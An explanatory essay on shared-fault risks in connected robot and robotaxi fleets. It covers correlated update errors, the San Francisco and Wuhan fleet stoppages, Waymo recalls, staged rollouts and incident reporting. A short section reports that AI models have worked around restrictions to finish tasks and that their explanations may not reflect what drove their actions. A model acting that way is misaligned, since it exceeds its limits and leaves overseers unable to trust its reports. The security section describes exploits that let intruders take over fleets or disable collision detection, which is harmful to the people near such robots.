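Nearly every accident described so far involved one machine at one site, and usually one victim. The robot that killed Regina Elsea in Alabama had no connection with the one that killed Wanda Holbrook in Michigan a year earlier. When a gate switch fails at one plant, the switches at other plants keep working, so accidents happen one at a time and investigators can learn from each before the next.

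A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many machines fail together, is an exception to this pattern. Engineers already guard against such failures inside a single safety system, for example by building its two channels from different parts. Robots controlled by foundation models could fail together on a much larger scale because, as Feng and colleagues explain, update pipelines and cloud services connect a whole fleet to shared models. The robots therefore share a model's mistakes, an update can change all of them within days, and those that depend on a remote server lose access to it at the same moment.

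Even robots from competing manufacturers may share a weakness. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that flaws in widely used visual encoders pass to every system built on them.

### Ten thousand robots

Suppose a company operates 10,000 robots, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of making a dangerous error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the fleet averages one every 100 days. Two or more would happen on the same day about once every 55 years.

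Now suppose the robots never err separately, but a faulty update sometimes makes 5,000 of them err on the same day. The average stays at 0.01 errors a day only if this happens once every 500,000 days, or about 1,370 years.

| | Independent errors | Faulty update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average errors per day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one error in a year | 97% | 0.07% |
| Errors on a day when something goes wrong | Almost always 1 | 5,000 |
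| Most likely record after ten years | About 37 errors | No errors |

An error can hurt someone only if a person is within the robot's reach. If one robot in 100 has a person within reach, the faulty update endangers about 50 people in a day. When errors are independent, the company can investigate each one and remove its cause before many more occur, but the faulty update causes many errors before the company can investigate the first.

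Equal averages also require an extremely reliable update process. If a company updates its robots every month, only about one in 16,000 updates could be this bad.

A clean record would not show that the company had met this standard either. Even if such updates were ten times as likely, the fleet would have a 93% chance of having none in a decade. This weakens the earlier calculation in which 1,000 robots gather three million hours of evidence in 125 days, because it assumes that each robot meets its own hazards at its own times. If a power cut triggers the fault, it would test all 1,000 robots in one city at once, which counts as a single test, and 125 days may pass without a power cut.

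### Robotaxis that stopped together

Robotaxis are the best source of real examples, because companies already run thousands of them on shared software. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fleet there at 800 to 1,000, so the higher figure may be a count of stalls rather than cars. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

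Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request for remote confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo said it could not keep up with these requests, Smart Cities Dive reports.

Remote workers can quickly fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes a minute. About three requests arrive per minute, which ten workers can easily handle. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive per minute, and the workers fall behind by 90 a minute. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet.

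A warehouse could face the same shortage if a network fault or a new kind of packaging stopped all its robots in one morning. People would have to go in and clear dozens of machines at once, under pressure to restart. Robots have killed many workers during this kind of job, so the stoppage may lead to injuries even if it doesn't injure anyone directly.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). They said nobody was injured, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

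Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than had a driving software fault. If so, a more capable driving model would not have prevented the stoppage. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic. After the stoppage, China suspended new robotaxi licences and kept companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

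A whole fleet of cars stopping at once can cause trouble, especially during an emergency, even though stopping is usually sensible for one car that has lost its connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis getting in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

### One software release, 3,067 cars

A shared fault can also keep a fleet moving when it should stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After stopping for a school bus, a car sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Earlier software also included the instruction to avoid blocking buses,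 but the instruction caused this behaviour only when combined with the new predictions.

All 3,067 cars in the recall had the defect. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, recorded the first known event on 22 September, and finished updating the fleet on 17 November. The cars received 12 related citations and had no related collisions.

Thousands of cars had the same defect, but they did not all fail at the same moment, because a car failed only when it met a school bus and made the wrong prediction. The 5,000 simultaneous errors in the earlier example are an extreme case. Many shared faults will instead cause scattered errors that look unrelated until someone compares them.

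Errors cluster when several machines meet the same situation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Human drivers make this mistake too, but one driver making it doesn't make the next six more likely to do the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software by 29 June.

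*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem continued, with at least eight more such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, but three cars entered closed lanes a few days later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars as a result, apparently its whole fleet. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

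An update can reach every machine without fixing them all, and the school bus update may also have failed. Federal investigators are examining it because most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Central control still has a large advantage over how factories learn from accidents. On 20 April 2026, one unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded road that it could not cross, and the company made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The later recall covered 3,791 cars. By contrast, the new program after Holbrook's death protected people on only one production line. Plants with similar lines would have had to hear about the accident and make their own changes.

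### Security flaws in commercial robots

An intruder who took over the channels a company uses to correct its robots could use those channels to misdirect the robots. In 2025, a security researcher found flaws that would have let outsiders send Pudu Robotics' service robots anywhere and make them carry out any command, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025). Pudu had about 23% of the market for service robots of this kind.

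In April, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported a flaw in an older Unitree robot. Unitree said its newer models, including its humanoids, were unaffected. In September, researchers disclosed a different flaw that affected humanoids and newer four-legged robots. An attack using it could spread wirelessly from one robot to another. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports one researcher's warning that an intruder might gain "an army of robots". Later in September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

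Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme had shown an attack spreading between only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse. Unitree fixed part of the problem on its own servers, but the flaws inside the robot will take longer to fix.

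The researchers found these flaws through deliberate testing, and the reports describe no injuries from them. Laflamme's most important warning for workplace safety is that an intruder could turn off the G1's collision detection. A person beside the robot would then suddenly lose a safeguard that had appeared to be working. The Edge Singapore points out that even an intrusion that doesn't make any robot move could stop work across a site while people rush to check and disconnect the machines.

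### Models that work around limits

A robot might also exceed its limits without an intruder, since AI models have sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. Workers do something similar when they disable a gate switch to meet a quota, but they risk being crushed, while a model has no body to protect. A worker can also explain afterwards why the safe method was too slow, whereas a model's explanation may not reflect what produced the action. Finally, workers' habits vary from plant to plant with the quota and the supervisor, but every copy of a model has the same tendencies from training.

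As with workers, making the task possible within the limits may help, because the robot should then need to exceed them less often. But the surveys of how often people bypass safeguards don't show how often a model would.

### Could a fleet cause a catastrophe?

People disagree about whether robots could kill hundreds or thousands of people at once. One view is that past accidents are no evidence either way. The robot arms in those accidents could not coordinate, leave their bases or pursue a goal, so the accidents can't show what would happen if someone misdirected a fleet, or if a model controlling one pursued the wrong goal. The arms killed people one at a time, as we would expect even if a connected fleet could kill many.

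The opposing view is that physical limits cap the damage robots can do, whatever their commands or goals. About 16,000 humanoids from several manufacturers were installed worldwide in 2025, or one for every 500,000 people. A Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a battery. A bolted-down arm can't hurt anyone outside its reach, and people can often leave the room, close a door or press a stop button.

Some of these limits could weaken quickly. Robots that connect themselves to a charger can keep working until someone cuts power to the charger. Companies might also use foundation models to control robot arms they already own, which could increase the number of connected robots much faster than factories can build new ones. A fleet can also endanger people without touching them, as the blocked ambulance in San Francisco showed.

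Several facts would help to decide between these views:

- How many robots accept commands or updates from the same source, and how quickly can that source change them all?
- How many people are within reach of those robots at a given moment, and can they get away?
- Do the local stops still work if an intruder or a faulty model controls the robot's main computer?
- How long can the robots run without anyone's help?
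- What do they handle? A fleet that moves cardboard boxes could do less damage than one that handles medicines or industrial chemicals.

The argument from physical limits seems stronger at present for deaths from direct contact, because there are few mobile robots and many work away from crowds. It is weaker for disruption to hospitals, supplies or emergency services. The low number of past robot deaths does not add much support in either case, because those deaths would look the same whichever view was right.

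### Updating a few robots first

Companies can reduce the risk of a bad update by installing it in stages. Suppose an update gives each robot a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous error per day. A company that installed it on a whole fleet of 10,000 robots would see about ten errors on the first day. If the company started with 100 robots instead, it would see one error every ten days on average, and could probably stop the rollout after one or two.

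But the first stage has to last long enough for errors to appear. The company would need to watch those 100 robots for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which is a long wait when new versions come out every few months. If each robot's chance of an error were one in a million per day, the same test would take about 82 years.

Staging also misses faults whose trigger doesn't occur during the trial. Waymo's school bus release was dated almost a month before its broad deployment, but the first known event came after that deployment. A company can improve the trial by running it at varied sites and cutting the robots' network connection. It should also keep the old version ready to reinstall.

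Staging also delays good updates. Waymo took 12 days to install the school bus fix across its fleet, and some cars still had the defect during that time. When a fault is already endangering people, restricting what the robots may do is often faster and safer than rushing out new software. Waymo restricted its cars in this way when it took them off freeways.

A separate safety controller in each robot limits the damage from bad updates that get through, as long as it does not depend on the same update or network connection as the model. If a company can change both the model and the force limits with one remote command, a mistake or an intruder can compromise both at once. Requiring someone at the site to approve changes to the limits would prevent this, though it would be slower.

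Each robot also needs a response to a lost connection that is safe even when every other robot responds the same way. A wheeled robot might move out of the aisle before stopping, and a humanoid might put down its load and sit. But fifty robots heading for the same parking area could block the exit, so a plant should rehearse a lost connection with the whole fleet.

### Who has to report a failure

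American regulators learn about robotaxi failures partly because companies must report them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. Recall reports also cover defects that have not caused a crash, such as the one involving school buses, and list the software version, the number of vehicles affected and the date of each decision.

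Crash reporting also has gaps. Under the current order, which took effect in June 2025, companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because the car needed towing, if there was no death, hospital transport, airbag deployment or collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports criticised this change.

The United States has no equivalent order for robots. Employers must report severe injuries to OSHA, but not incidents in which a robot lunges but hits no one, and the injury codes don't show what was controlling a robot. The OECD's incident monitor relies on press coverage, and The Machine Record, a private registry, cannot make manufacturers disclose anything.

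A broader bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require high-risk AI incidents to be reported to the federal government, according to PYMNTS. It was introduced in June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as still with a House committee. Such a law would help less with robots if it counted only deaths and major disruption as incidents, because it would miss the small errors that could reveal a shared fault early.

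Suppose one robot at each of five plants makes an unexpected movement in the week after a software update, and nobody is hurt. Each plant may treat the movement as a glitch and restart the robot. Someone who received all five reports, with the software versions, could see the connection and ask the manufacturer to halt the update. They would also need to know how many hours robots had run that version, because five unexpected movements in a thousand hours would be far more alarming than five in ten million.
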